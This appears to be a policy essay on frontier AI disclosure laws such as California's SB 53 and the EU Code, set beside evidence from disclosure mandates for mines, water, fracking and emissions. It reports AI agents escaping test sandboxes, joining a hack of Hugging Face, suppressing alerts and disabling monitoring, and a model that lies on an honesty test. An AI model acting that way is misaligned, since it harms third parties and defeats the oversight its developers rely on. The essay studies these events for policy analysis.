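Anthropic published a redacted risk report in August 2026, and Amodei cited it in September as one of the ways the company informs the public about AI's dangers. In November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concluded in a review that the report had understated how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's own progress.

In a separate assessment that month, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR used internal company data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up.

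The understatement may not have been deliberate, since acceleration is difficult to measure and a report can go out of date within weeks when progress is this fast. Still, the mistake made the company's technology look less alarming, and readers of the August report couldn't have discovered it themselves. They learned of it because Anthropic gave an outside group access to its data and the group published an unwelcome conclusion. Anthropic evidently had some incentive to be open, but its own report wasn't enough to inform readers accurately.

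The dispute at OpenAI is about the same kind of outside contact. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

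The researchers reject that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's messages about the firings had discouraged employees from disagreeing openly about safety.

Outsiders can't settle this without seeing what the researchers shared and what instructions they had. A company can have legitimate secrets, including security details that would help an attacker, and can reasonably dismiss people who leak them. If the researchers are right, OpenAI punished the kind of communication that lets outsiders check its claims. Either way, the case suggests that an employee who talks to an outside evaluator takes a personal risk, though it reveals nothing about how safe OpenAI's models are. SB 53 may not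 remove that risk, because its whistleblower rules protect reports to authorities and to certain people inside the company.

### What careful companies reveal about careless ones

The best evidence of restraint comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which also had the top two scores in both the White House study and the framework assessment. They are the companies most likely to behave well, so their conduct is a poor guide to how others behave. xAI tied for the lowest score in the 2025 Index, and its framework got 5 percent for measures to reduce risk, compared with 41 percent for Anthropic.

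Averaging across companies understates how much the careless ones matter. If four developers each have a 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year and a fifth has a 2 percent chance, the chance that at least one does is about 2.4 percent. Halving the risk from the four careful developers would lower the total only to about 2.2 percent, while making the fifth as careful as the others would lower it to about 0.5 percent.

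Defenders of voluntary action can reasonably argue that the careful companies also have the most capable models and that a careless company with a weak model can do little damage, but this holds only while the careful companies stay ahead. Amodei himself estimates that American rivals are usually within a few months of each other and that Chinese models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind. If Anthropic takes a precaution with a dangerous capability this year and a careless rival later develops the same capability, the precaution protects people from that rival only if the rival copies it too.

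The twelve frameworks and Amodei's experience with recruits suggest that some copying happens, but he doesn't think this is enough. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports his warning that the public shouldn't trust large technology companies to regulate themselves. Lifland expects many problems with letting the government block dangerous models, but supports it because he trusts companies even less to weigh the risks on the public's behalf.

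The companies that ignored their promises also complicate the case for the American laws. Some, such as Inflection, are probably too small for the full duties of SB 53 to apply, and others are based abroad, where California would find it harder to enforce the law.

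## What developers have done since disclosure became compulsory

The EU's duties began in August 2025 and SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so there is now some direct evidence of how developers respond to compulsory disclosure. Most of it concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, and it covers their documents much more than their conduct.

### New frameworks beside the old ones

The leading American developers had safety frameworks before SB 53 took effect, so the law can't explain why they adopted them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025) listed twelve companies with published policies: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. For the listed companies it covers, SB 53 could only change what their frameworks said or stop companies from abandoning them.

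On 19 December 2025, Anthropic became the first major developer to explain how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). It already had a detailed voluntary framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, but wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for the law. Anthropic says the new document covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI and loss of control, and sorts models into tiers by ability.

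In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher calls Anthropic's compliance framework "significantly thinner" than its voluntary policy. She writes for the Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks companies' safety promises and campaigns for stronger ones. She says the framework defines risk tiers but doesn't bind Anthropic to any particular safeguard at each tier. The detailed commitments stayed in the voluntary policy, so California can't fine Anthropic for breaking them.

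In February 2026 Anthropic also removed the central promise of its voluntary policy, to pause development if it couldn't meet its own safety thresholds. Competition explains this better than SB 53 does. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told Time magazine that the company couldn't make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, described "enormous" pressure to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities, though he didn't think it had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions.

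Critics had warned that fines would encourage vague promises, and Anthropic's two documents suggest they were right, even about a company that endorsed the law. But SB 53's ban on misleading statements could still apply to claims Anthropic makes in both documents, including the voluntary policy.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned promises to pause if their models approached certain dangers, according to the latest safety index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that assesses AI companies. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports the finding.

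### OpenAI's documents compared

OpenAI published its compliance document, the Frontier Governance Framework, on 28 May 2026, almost five months after SB 53 took effect. Until then, its voluntary Preparedness Framework presumably served as its framework under the law. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework is still "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks, and that the new document applies parts of it to specific legal obligations.

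This table compares the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework with OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026).

| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Legal role | Voluntary | California framework and public summary for the EU Code |
| Which models | No legal computing threshold | Models that meet the Californian or EU definition |
| Cyberattacks | "High" and "Critical" levels | Three tiers, the top two defined almost identically to the old levels |
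| Biological and chemical weapons | "High" and "Critical" levels | Three tiers, the top two defined almost identically to the old levels |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | A subject for research | Part of a wider weapons category, with more research promised |
| Loss of control | Levels for AI self-improvement only | Three tiers, mostly "exploratory" |
| Manipulation | Not a risk category | A risk category without defined tiers |

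The thresholds for cyberattacks and biological weapons, the parts of the document most likely to affect a release, barely changed. OpenAI mainly renamed its old levels and added a tier below them.

The additions are easier to trace to particular laws. The definition of loss of control includes conduct that would be "murder, assault, extortion, or theft" if a person did it, a list taken from SB 53. Manipulation isn't a catastrophic risk under SB 53, but it is one of the four risks that the EU's Code requires signatories to assess. Marchetti points out in *OpenAI Publishes Frontier Governance Framework Aligning with California and EU AI Regulations* that OpenAI had earlier dropped manipulation from the Preparedness Framework. The return of manipulation is probably the clearest case of a disclosure law changing what a developer writes about.

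That change has amounted to little so far. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. That may well be true of propaganda campaigns, but it gives outsiders no threshold to hold the company to.

The governance clauses are more concrete. The board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary now oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. Material changes to the framework go to that board and to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI promises to publish each change with a justification within 30 days, the deadline in SB 53. On outside testing, OpenAI says only that it "may solicit" expert input. The framework applies to released models and "in some cases" to models OpenAI uses internally, but OpenAI does not specify which cases.

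In August 2025, METR wrote a sample framework for a hypothetical developer, mainly following the EU's Code, and in November it revised the text to take account of SB 53. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) sets the two versions side by side and marks which law each clause comes from. The revision adds sections for reports on the risks of internal use and for a public log of changes, but keeps most of the original structure. A company that followed the Code closely would therefore have had little to add for California.

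### Disputed releases

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, called it the first OpenAI model to reach "high" for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework, according to Fortune (2026).

Within days of the release, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release. If so, OpenAI had failed to follow its own framework, which SB 53 prohibits.

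OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, though it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous", Fortune (2026) reported on 10 February. It said the extra safeguards were necessary only for a model that combined high cyber ability with long-range autonomy (the ability to work alone on long tasks), and that its safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex had explained this.

A weakness of this reply is that, according to Gallagher, OpenAI admits it has no robust way to measure long-range autonomy. On OpenAI's own reading, then, the duty depended on a test it couldn't reliably run. Gallagher adds that two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, found the original wording clear. But the dispute concerned only one group of safeguards, and OpenAI did apply others, including automated monitoring and restricted access to the most advanced abilities.

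This dispute was about a possible violation of the law, with a penalty of up to $1 million, while a similar one in 2025 would have been about a broken promise. But only the attorney general could act on the complaint, and no independent body decides such questions before a model is released.

The Midas Project made a broader complaint in September, reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI's new framework describes risk tiers, but the company's reports on the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra didn't assign any tiers. The Midas Project counted at least three violations. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with the law. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra under the Preparedness Framework and given GPT-6 Astra the highest rating for cyber ability.

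OpenAI has some room under the framework, because it promises to use the tiers only "where appropriate and practicable". The stronger part of the complaint concerns loss of control, which the Midas Project says isn't assessed under the Preparedness Framework. SB 53 required OpenAI to summarize the result if it assessed that danger under its new framework, and if it didn't assess it, it may not have followed the new framework.

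Gallagher also criticizes two other companies:

- **Google** released an updated "Deep Think" mode of Gemini 3 on 12 February 2026. It scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google said the mode ran on the older model, whose published safety evaluations still applied, and that further tests had confirmed it was safe. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher suspects that the updated mode had been running on the new model all along. If she is right, users had a new frontier model for seven days before Google published a report on it.
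- **xAI** promised in August 2025 not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 percent, and said the limit didn't apply to a coding model. SB 53 wasn't yet in force. The same decision in 2026 could have led to a fine.

If Gallagher is right about Google, the report was one week late, compared with about three weeks for Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025. That would be an improvement, but two releases are too few to establish a trend.

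### Whether the laws required a report on the Hugging Face hack

The July 2026 hack of Hugging Face is the best test so far of the incident rules. About 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in it over about two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). They gained access to five customer datasets. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, before anyone had publicly connected it to OpenAI, and OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

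California did not require a report on the hack. The state said the hack fell below SB 53's threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

Since the hack injured nobody, only the clause on models that deceive their developers could have applied. KQED says the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. This is slightly too broad, since the exclusion covers tests designed to provoke deception and OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability. But a prosecutor would have had to show that the models deceived OpenAI in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. If the clause had applied, OpenAI would have had to report the incident within 15 days of discovering it, or by 5 August at the latest.

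New York and Illinois could not have required a report of the hack because their laws weren't yet in force. New York copied most of California's definitions, so a similar hack in 2027 would probably fall outside its reporting rule too. If it did count, the developer would have 72 hours to report it.

**The EU's Code** probably did require a report. Under its five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, OpenAI's report would have been due no later than 26 July. One of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, belonged to a family that OpenAI was then bringing to market. Under the European Commission's guidelines, which METR quotes, a model's life begins with its main training run, so being tested before release doesn't exempt a model. The other model hadn't been released, and its status is less clear.

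OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities. But reports to the European AI Office are confidential, so outsiders can't easily check whether OpenAI filed one. The office's power to impose fines began on 2 August, a week after the report would have been due.

All these deadlines start when the developer learns of an incident. California alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs of trouble for weeks and realized it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI needed better monitoring, and a shorter deadline would not have helped much. SB 53 lets each company decide how much monitoring to promise.

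### What California learned, and how

The public can't tell how many confidential incident reports developers have made, if any, until the Office of Emergency Services produces its first yearly summary in 2027.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, learned about other incidents through his ordinary investigative powers. His office announced an investigation of OpenAI in September 2026, served a subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the attorney general's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. Xinhua, citing the same filing, reported that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

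About two thirds of the known incidents were therefore not public, even though OpenAI was under intense scrutiny and was asking for stricter laws. This is evidence against the claim that developers already have enough reason to disclose their failures. The evidence would be stronger if the complaint's figures included severity, since some of the 80 may have been trivial escapes that OpenAI saw no reason to announce.

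The complaint also accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details about all the incidents it knew of and of answering subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages. But OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company had worked constructively with the attorney general and had published detailed technical and independent reports, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). He also said the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major laboratory has identified.

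Bonta brought the case under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which are much older than SB 53. A violation of SB 53 could still be part of the argument, because unfair competition law covers "unlawful" business practices. But SB 53 itself provides only for a fine, while the older laws let a court order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits.

The unfair competition penalty is $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the total would be $400,000, less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. Counting violations another way, such as by the number of people misled, could produce a much larger total. For a company as valuable as OpenAI, the court orders probably matter more than either penalty.

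Other officials also used powers that didn't come from a transparency law. On 3 August, fifteen states led by Iowa demanded information from OpenAI about the hack, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* mentions reports that the Federal Trade Commission was likely to escalate an inquiry into OpenAI and other developers. Opponents of SB 53 can fairly say that general laws have done more in this case than SB 53 has. Supporters can reply that the general laws produced the information only after a public disaster, and that a better reporting rule would have produced it earlier.

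### Who signed the EU's Code

When the EU's duties began in August 2025, most of the leading Western developers had signed the Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act.

Signing the Code doesn't guarantee that a company will tell the public more. Mistral signed, yet it wasn't among the twelve companies with published safety policies that METR listed four months later. This may be legal, because the Code requires public summaries only where necessary. Meta, which didn't sign, must still comply with the AI Act. Whether a company signed is therefore a poor measure of its openness or safety.

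### Reports on internal use

Much of the danger in 2026 came from models that developers were still testing or using only internally. According to Boone, OpenAI reported in October that some agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. SB 53 requires developers to send summaries of the risks of internal use to the state, and the EU's Code requires companies to describe how they use their models, including to develop other models.

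Neither specifies what information these documents should contain, as *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out. A company could tell California officials that it has assessed the risk and found it acceptable, without giving them enough detail to dispute that conclusion.

Charnock and colleagues propose questions whose answers officials could compare across companies:

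- Do models usually work without human direction for seconds, minutes, hours or days?
- What share of the changes to the systems that train new models does a human expert review?
- Has the company tried to make its models fool the monitors?
- Roughly how many employees can use the internal models, and which uses does the company prohibit?

They recognize that the answers could reveal research strategy to rivals or help someone evade the safeguards. Competitors might also speed up if they learned that a company had moved much of its computing power to internal research. They therefore suggest publishing only general summaries and giving the details to regulators or trusted outsiders. They also suggest updating benchmark scores at each major change to an internal model or every 90 days, whichever comes first.

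The question about fooling the monitors seems the most useful, because it concerns evidence as well as policy. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems. He found several new vulnerabilities, which a written summary from Anthropic could not have included because the company hadn't found them.

In their November 2026 follow-up to the California report, Ziosi and colleagues list basic questions California still has to settle as it implements SB 53, such as which companies the law should cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. One coauthor, Michael Chen, now works at the Office of Emergency Services, which handles those reports.

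### Why it is hard to credit or blame the law

If every large developer publishes a framework and a report for each release in 2026, SB 53 might be the reason, but the companies might have done the same without it. Much of the law's content comes from their existing practice, as Anthropic acknowledged when endorsing it, so a company that changed nothing would look as if it were obeying the law.

There is also no good comparison group. SB 53 took effect for all the large American developers on the same day. Smaller companies have fewer duties, but they have less money and usually less capable models. Chinese developers face different rules and different political pressure. The obvious alternative is to compare releases from before and after the law, but there are few of them.

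Even a perfect record in the law's first year would be weak statistical evidence that the law had worked. For example, suppose two of eight major releases had late reports in the year before the law and none of eight did in the year after. If the two late reports had fallen at random among the sixteen releases, both would have landed in the year before the law 23 percent of the time.

Other changes happened at the same time. OpenAI's models received their first "high" cyber rating in February and their first "critical" one in September, so the company had more danger to report. The Hugging Face hack brought lawsuits and press attention. Developers preparing to sell shares had to describe their risks to investors. Any of these could make a company publish more, and some could make it publish less.

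The wording of documents avoids part of this problem. OpenAI's definition of loss of control uses SB 53's list of crimes, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence, and the company had shown little interest in bringing manipulation back before that became part of the Code. But copied wording can only show that the law changed a document, not that anyone at OpenAI tested a model differently because of it.

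The clearest change in conduct in 2026 followed an accident, the Hugging Face hack. OpenAI said afterwards that it was building more isolated test environments, tightening limits on internet access and adding monitoring, according to Xinhua. SB 53 had not led OpenAI to take these steps before the hack. The law may have prevented other accidents, but nobody outside the company could know whether it did.

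Showing that disclosure laws change developers' conduct would require dated internal records. A test plan could show whether a developer added an evaluation because its framework required one, and whether it finished the evaluation before release. Minutes of a launch meeting could show whether managers delayed a model because releasing it would have violated the framework. Logs could show how quickly a company noticed that an agent had escaped, and whether it was getting faster. Records from before and after a company's framework became binding would be especially useful, as would cases where the law required something that the company's voluntary policy did not.

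SB 53 doesn't require developers to publish such records, and the companies have obvious reasons to keep them private. Outside evaluators could collect some of them if they had access similar to that of employees. Bonta's lawsuit might also make some public, since he alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and would need to prove it in court.

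## What compulsory disclosure has done in other industries

Companies in several older industries have had to publish safety or pollution records for years. Those industries also keep counts of injuries, violations and emissions, so economists can measure what happened after each law took effect. Most of them use a method called difference-in-differences. If injuries fall by 20 percent at mines that a new law covers and by 8 percent at mines it doesn't cover, economists using this method credit the law with the difference, 12 percentage points. That estimate is correct only if injuries would have followed the same trend in both groups without the law.

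Several careful studies find that disclosure reduced harm, often by about a tenth. But the best-known health benefit credited to a disclosure law probably never happened, and another law seems to have left sick patients worse off.

### Mine injuries

In April 2010 a disaster at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded with a section of the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mainly about finance. The section required mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission to list their serious safety violations in their financial reports and to announce any "imminent danger order" from an inspector within four business days. All of this information was already public, because the federal mine inspectorate had posted violations on its website since 2000, usually within a day of an inspection.

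*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compared the registered companies' mines with other mines. Citations per hour of inspection fell by about 11 percent and injuries by 13 percent at the registered companies' mines, relative to the others. Coal miners also produced less per hour, which raised labor costs by about 0.9 percent of revenue. Investors seem to have driven at least part of the change. A company's shares fell by an average of 0.41 percent when it announced an imminent danger order, and mutual funds reduced their holdings, especially funds that promise socially responsible investment.

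The main weakness is that the disaster alone could have produced the improvement, if public anger frightened companies with shareholders more than private owners. Christensen and colleagues checked this against 2006, when Congress passed another mine safety law after fatal accidents. That law applied to all mines, and both groups responded to it in the same way. Public anger is therefore less likely to explain the improvement, though it may have affected the two groups differently in 2010.

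The result weakens one argument against SB 53, that a mandate adds nothing where companies already publish the information. Here the information was already public, and companies still changed their conduct once it appeared where investors would see it. The comparison is limited, though, because government inspectors wrote the citations, while a frontier developer writes its own risk assessment.

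### Drinking water

Since 1998, American water systems that serve residents have had to report each year on the quality of their water, including any violations of federal standards. Systems with up to 500 customers need only provide the report on request. Larger ones must publish it, for example in a newspaper, and those with at least 10,000 customers must mail it.

Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, studied 517 drinking water systems in Massachusetts and found that the larger ones, which had to mail their reports, reduced total violations by 30 to 44 percent. Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2023), in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, extended the analysis to the whole country. They matched systems on either side of each size threshold by their characteristics and their records before the law. Disclosure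 reduced violations of health standards by about a third, and the effect lasted for at least the four years they could observe. They found little reliable evidence that mailing the report or posting it online had an additional effect.

Customers probably didn't cause this, because they can't switch to another water company and the effect didn't vary with their income or politics. Baker and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that managers learned from measuring and reporting, and then improved their procedures. They had no data on those procedures, so they inferred this from the explanations they could rule out. If they are right, a disclosure law can work even when few people read the documents. Such a law would probably have less effect on an AI developer that already assessed its models and wrote up the results.

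Some of the fall in violations may not be real. Earlier research in Massachusetts found water systems sampling strategically to avoid detecting violations, and Baker and colleagues could not check for this across more than 46,000 systems. States also passed on only about 76 percent of health violations to the federal database. Extra disinfectant kills bacteria but creates by-products that may cause cancer, so a utility could reduce one violation by risking another. Baker and colleagues tested for this kind of evasion and found no sign of it.

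### Fracking and water pollution

The best evidence that disclosure can reduce harm to outsiders comes from fracking, which extracts oil and gas by pumping fluid into rock. From about 2010, many states made operators disclose where each newly fractured well was, who ran it and which chemicals went into it.

Bonetti, Leuz and Michelon (2025), in *Internalizing Externalities*, combined data on 154,324 wells in 16 states with measurements from water monitoring stations. They compared levels of four salts common in fracking wastewater between areas with fracking and nearby areas without it, before and after each state's disclosure law. Salt concentrations fell by 9 to 14 percent, though the fall was generally not statistically significant for bromide. Another version of the paper, *Internalizing Externalities through Public Pressure* (2023), gives a range of 9 to 17 percent.

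The measurements came from rivers and streams, so operators could not have produced the improvement by changing what they reported. Salt levels normally jump three to six months after drilling starts, when a well produces a lot of wastewater. This jump shrank by 22 percent, which is also consistent with wells polluting less. Wastewater spills became less common. Operators drilled slightly fewer wells, but most of the improvement came from handling each well more carefully.

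Bonetti and colleagues also found that pressure on the operators came from local newspapers and anti-fracking groups. After the laws took effect, the newspapers wrote more about fracking's environmental effects, the groups gained volunteers, and protests became more frequent. Water quality improved more in counties with a local newspaper or environmental group.

States chose when to pass these laws, so a state where people were already angry about fracking might have passed one sooner and had cleaner water even without it. Bonetti and colleagues tested for this and concluded that the timing was plausibly unrelated to such trends. They also found no similar fall in pollution in areas with only conventional drilling, which the laws didn't cover. The study is observational, but its checks address the obvious objections better than most.

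### Greenhouse gases in Britain and the United States

In 2013 Britain required listed companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) found that affected companies reduced emissions by about 8 percent relative to listed companies elsewhere in Europe. Their gross profit margins didn't change significantly. The emissions figures came from verified records of individual plants under Europe's emissions trading system. The records cover only Europe, so companies could have moved some emissions to other continents.

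*Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure* (Jouvenot and Krueger, 2019) estimated that the same law reduced emissions by 16 percent, twice as much. It used emissions data that companies had disclosed voluntarily and estimates from private data firms, so the smaller figure is more trustworthy.

The American program allows a comparison between reporting only to the government and reporting publicly. Large industrial facilities began measuring their emissions in 2010, but the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) didn't publish the data until January 2012. Tomar (2023), in *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking*, found that emissions fell by 7.9 percent after publication, relative to similar facilities in Canada. He found no significant fall while the reports were confidential, but this result is less certain because he had to estimate what facilities emitted before 2010.

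Facilities seem to have used the data to compare themselves with their competitors. Those that emitted more than similar facilities made larger cuts afterwards. The effect was also larger in states whose senators favored action on climate change, which suggests managers were worried about future laws. Tomar found no strong evidence of pressure from investors, customers or the public.

Other researchers are less sure that total emissions fell. Bauckloh, Klein and colleagues found that companies in the program reduced emissions relative to their output, but not in total. *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions* (Yang, Muller and Liang, 2021) found that some power companies moved emissions from plants that had to report to smaller plants that didn't. Emissions fell by more than 7 percent at the large plants but rose by at least 25 percent at some exempt ones, according to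 NBER's *Emissions Disclosure Requirements Lower CO₂ Output* (2021).

A frontier developer could do something similar by moving risky work from released models, which require a public report, to internal models, which require only a confidential summary.

### The Toxics Release Inventory

America's best-known pollution disclosure law, passed in 1986, created the Toxics Release Inventory, a public record of the toxic chemicals that each industrial facility releases. Reported releases fell sharply, and people often credit the law.

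The dispute is about how much of the fall was real. Facilities supply the figures themselves and often estimate them, so a plant can reduce its reported total by changing how it calculates it. It can also switch to a chemical that isn't on the list. Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton compared the reports with readings from government air monitors in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (2006), and found that the monitors did not always show the large reductions that plants reported.

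Even accurate reports could not show what the law achieved, because the data begin with the law and nobody can use them to check whether releases were already falling. The Inventory probably did reduce pollution, given the results for water and carbon, but the famous decline in reported releases is poor evidence of how much.

### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In 1998 Los Angeles County began giving restaurants hygiene letter grades to display to customers. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that the grades had reduced hospital admissions for food poisoning by 20 percent compared with the rest of California. Nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide have since adopted restaurant grades, and officials or commentators often cited this result when debating whether to do so.

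Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, set out to build on the finding with a randomized trial in Seattle. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) report that the effect disappeared when they improved the data and methods. A severe salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California a few years before the grades were introduced, and hospital admissions were falling as it ended. The original data began in 1995, too late to show the whole outbreak.

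Ho and colleagues then applied the original method to Southern California counties that had not changed their grading and found the same "effect". When they used those counties as the comparison group and corrected an error in the statistical model, the effect in Los Angeles was close to zero.

In their reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by the original conclusion. They agreed that the fall was not significant when compared with the rest of Southern California, but suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene in neighboring counties too. Ho and colleagues had tested for such spillovers and found no significant ones. The outbreak is the better explanation because it accounts for the fall in both places without assuming that one county's grades made food safer across the region.

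The reanalysis didn't examine Jin and Leslie's other findings, that inspection scores rose and customers paid attention to them. Both could be true even if nobody's health improved. Ho (2012), in *Fudging the Nudge*, studied more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions and found serious flaws in how grading worked. In New York, scores varied so much between inspectors that the grades were unreliable.

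### Surgeons who avoided sick patients

In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania published report cards on how heart bypass patients fared with different hospitals and surgeons. The states wanted to help patients find good surgeons and to get bad surgeons to improve. But a surgeon can also get a better score by operating on healthier patients.

Suppose a surgeon has 90 patients who each have a 1 percent chance of dying and 10 who each have a 20 percent chance. The expected death rate is 2.9 percent. If the surgeon turns away the 10 sickest, the rate falls to 1 percent, although the surgeon is no better at operating. Officials can adjust the death rate to account for how ill patients are, but a doctor who examines a patient will notice things the adjustment misses.

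In *Is More Information Better?* (2003), Dranove, Kessler and colleagues used national data on elderly heart patients to see what changed in the two states. They found that providers did become more selective about which patients they treated. One benefit of the report cards was that more of the sickest patients went to teaching hospitals, which may be better equipped for difficult cases. But overall, treatment used more resources and patients' health got worse, especially among the sickest. They concluded that the report cards did more harm than good "at least in the short run", but could not say whether surgeons would eventually improve enough to reverse this.

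A published count of escaped models could similarly reward AI developers for running fewer difficult tests.

### The general case against mandated disclosure

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011) that such failures are normal. They say legislators like disclosure because it seems cheap and provokes little opposition, but most people don't read the documents, can't understand them or have too many to deal with. American home loans can involve 50 different disclosure forms. They called mandated disclosure a "spectacular failure", though at one point they treated the Los Angeles restaurant grades as an example of how simple disclosure could succeed.

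Their criticism applies best to documents meant to help ordinary people make a choice. It applies less well to the laws on mines, fracking and carbon, where investors, campaigners and competitors used the information. Few people will read a frontier AI framework before they open a chatbot, but SB 53 doesn't depend on them reading it.

It is harder to answer their argument that a legislature may feel a disclosure law has dealt with the problem and put off a rule that would work better. The opposite has happened so far in California, where legislators introduced AB 1 less than a year after SB 53 took effect. But they did so after a highly publicized hack, and might have been less eager without it.

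### Whether frontier AI meets the conditions

In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil studied 18 disclosure policies and argued that successful ones give people information that changes what they do, and companies then change their conduct in response. Their model case, the Los Angeles restaurant grades, turned out to be a poor example, but their reasoning doesn't depend on it. The successful laws suggest four conditions that make this response likely: a measurable outcome, comparable companies, an audience that can punish bad performance, and information that reaches this audience in a usable form.

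| Law | What people could count | Who measured it | Who probably drove the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine safety | Citations and injuries | Government inspectors, for citations | Investors |
| Drinking water | Violations of health standards | The water systems | The systems' own managers |
| Fracking | Salt in rivers and streams | Water monitoring stations | Local newspapers and campaigners |
| US greenhouse gases | Tons emitted | The facilities | Competitors and the threat of new laws |
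| Frontier AI (SB 53) | No agreed measure | The developers | Too early to know |

**A measurable outcome.** Frontier AI fails this condition most clearly, because catastrophic risk can't be counted each year the way injuries or emissions can. If a law cut the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 2 percent to 1 percent, the chance of getting through ten years without one would rise from about 82 percent to 90 percent. A decade without a catastrophe would be very weak evidence that the law had worked.

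Near misses are more common, and officials could count those instead. The mine study divided citations by hours of inspection, so a mine didn't look worse just because inspectors spent more time there. Developers could similarly report how often agents escaped per thousand hours of testing. They would need a shared definition of an escape and someone outside the company to check the logs, and SB 53 doesn't require any of these steps.

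The American carbon reporting program covered more than 6,200 facilities in 2010, and all of them reported in the same units, so they could be compared. There are only a few frontier developers, and SB 53 lets each choose its own thresholds and tests, so readers often can't tell which company's model is more dangerous.

One advantage of having so few developers is that each employs experts who can understand its competitors' reports, so the benchmarking that Tomar found could happen in frontier AI too. A safety team that sees a rival run a useful test can ask managers why their own company doesn't. This would work better if the reports described tests in enough detail for others to repeat them.

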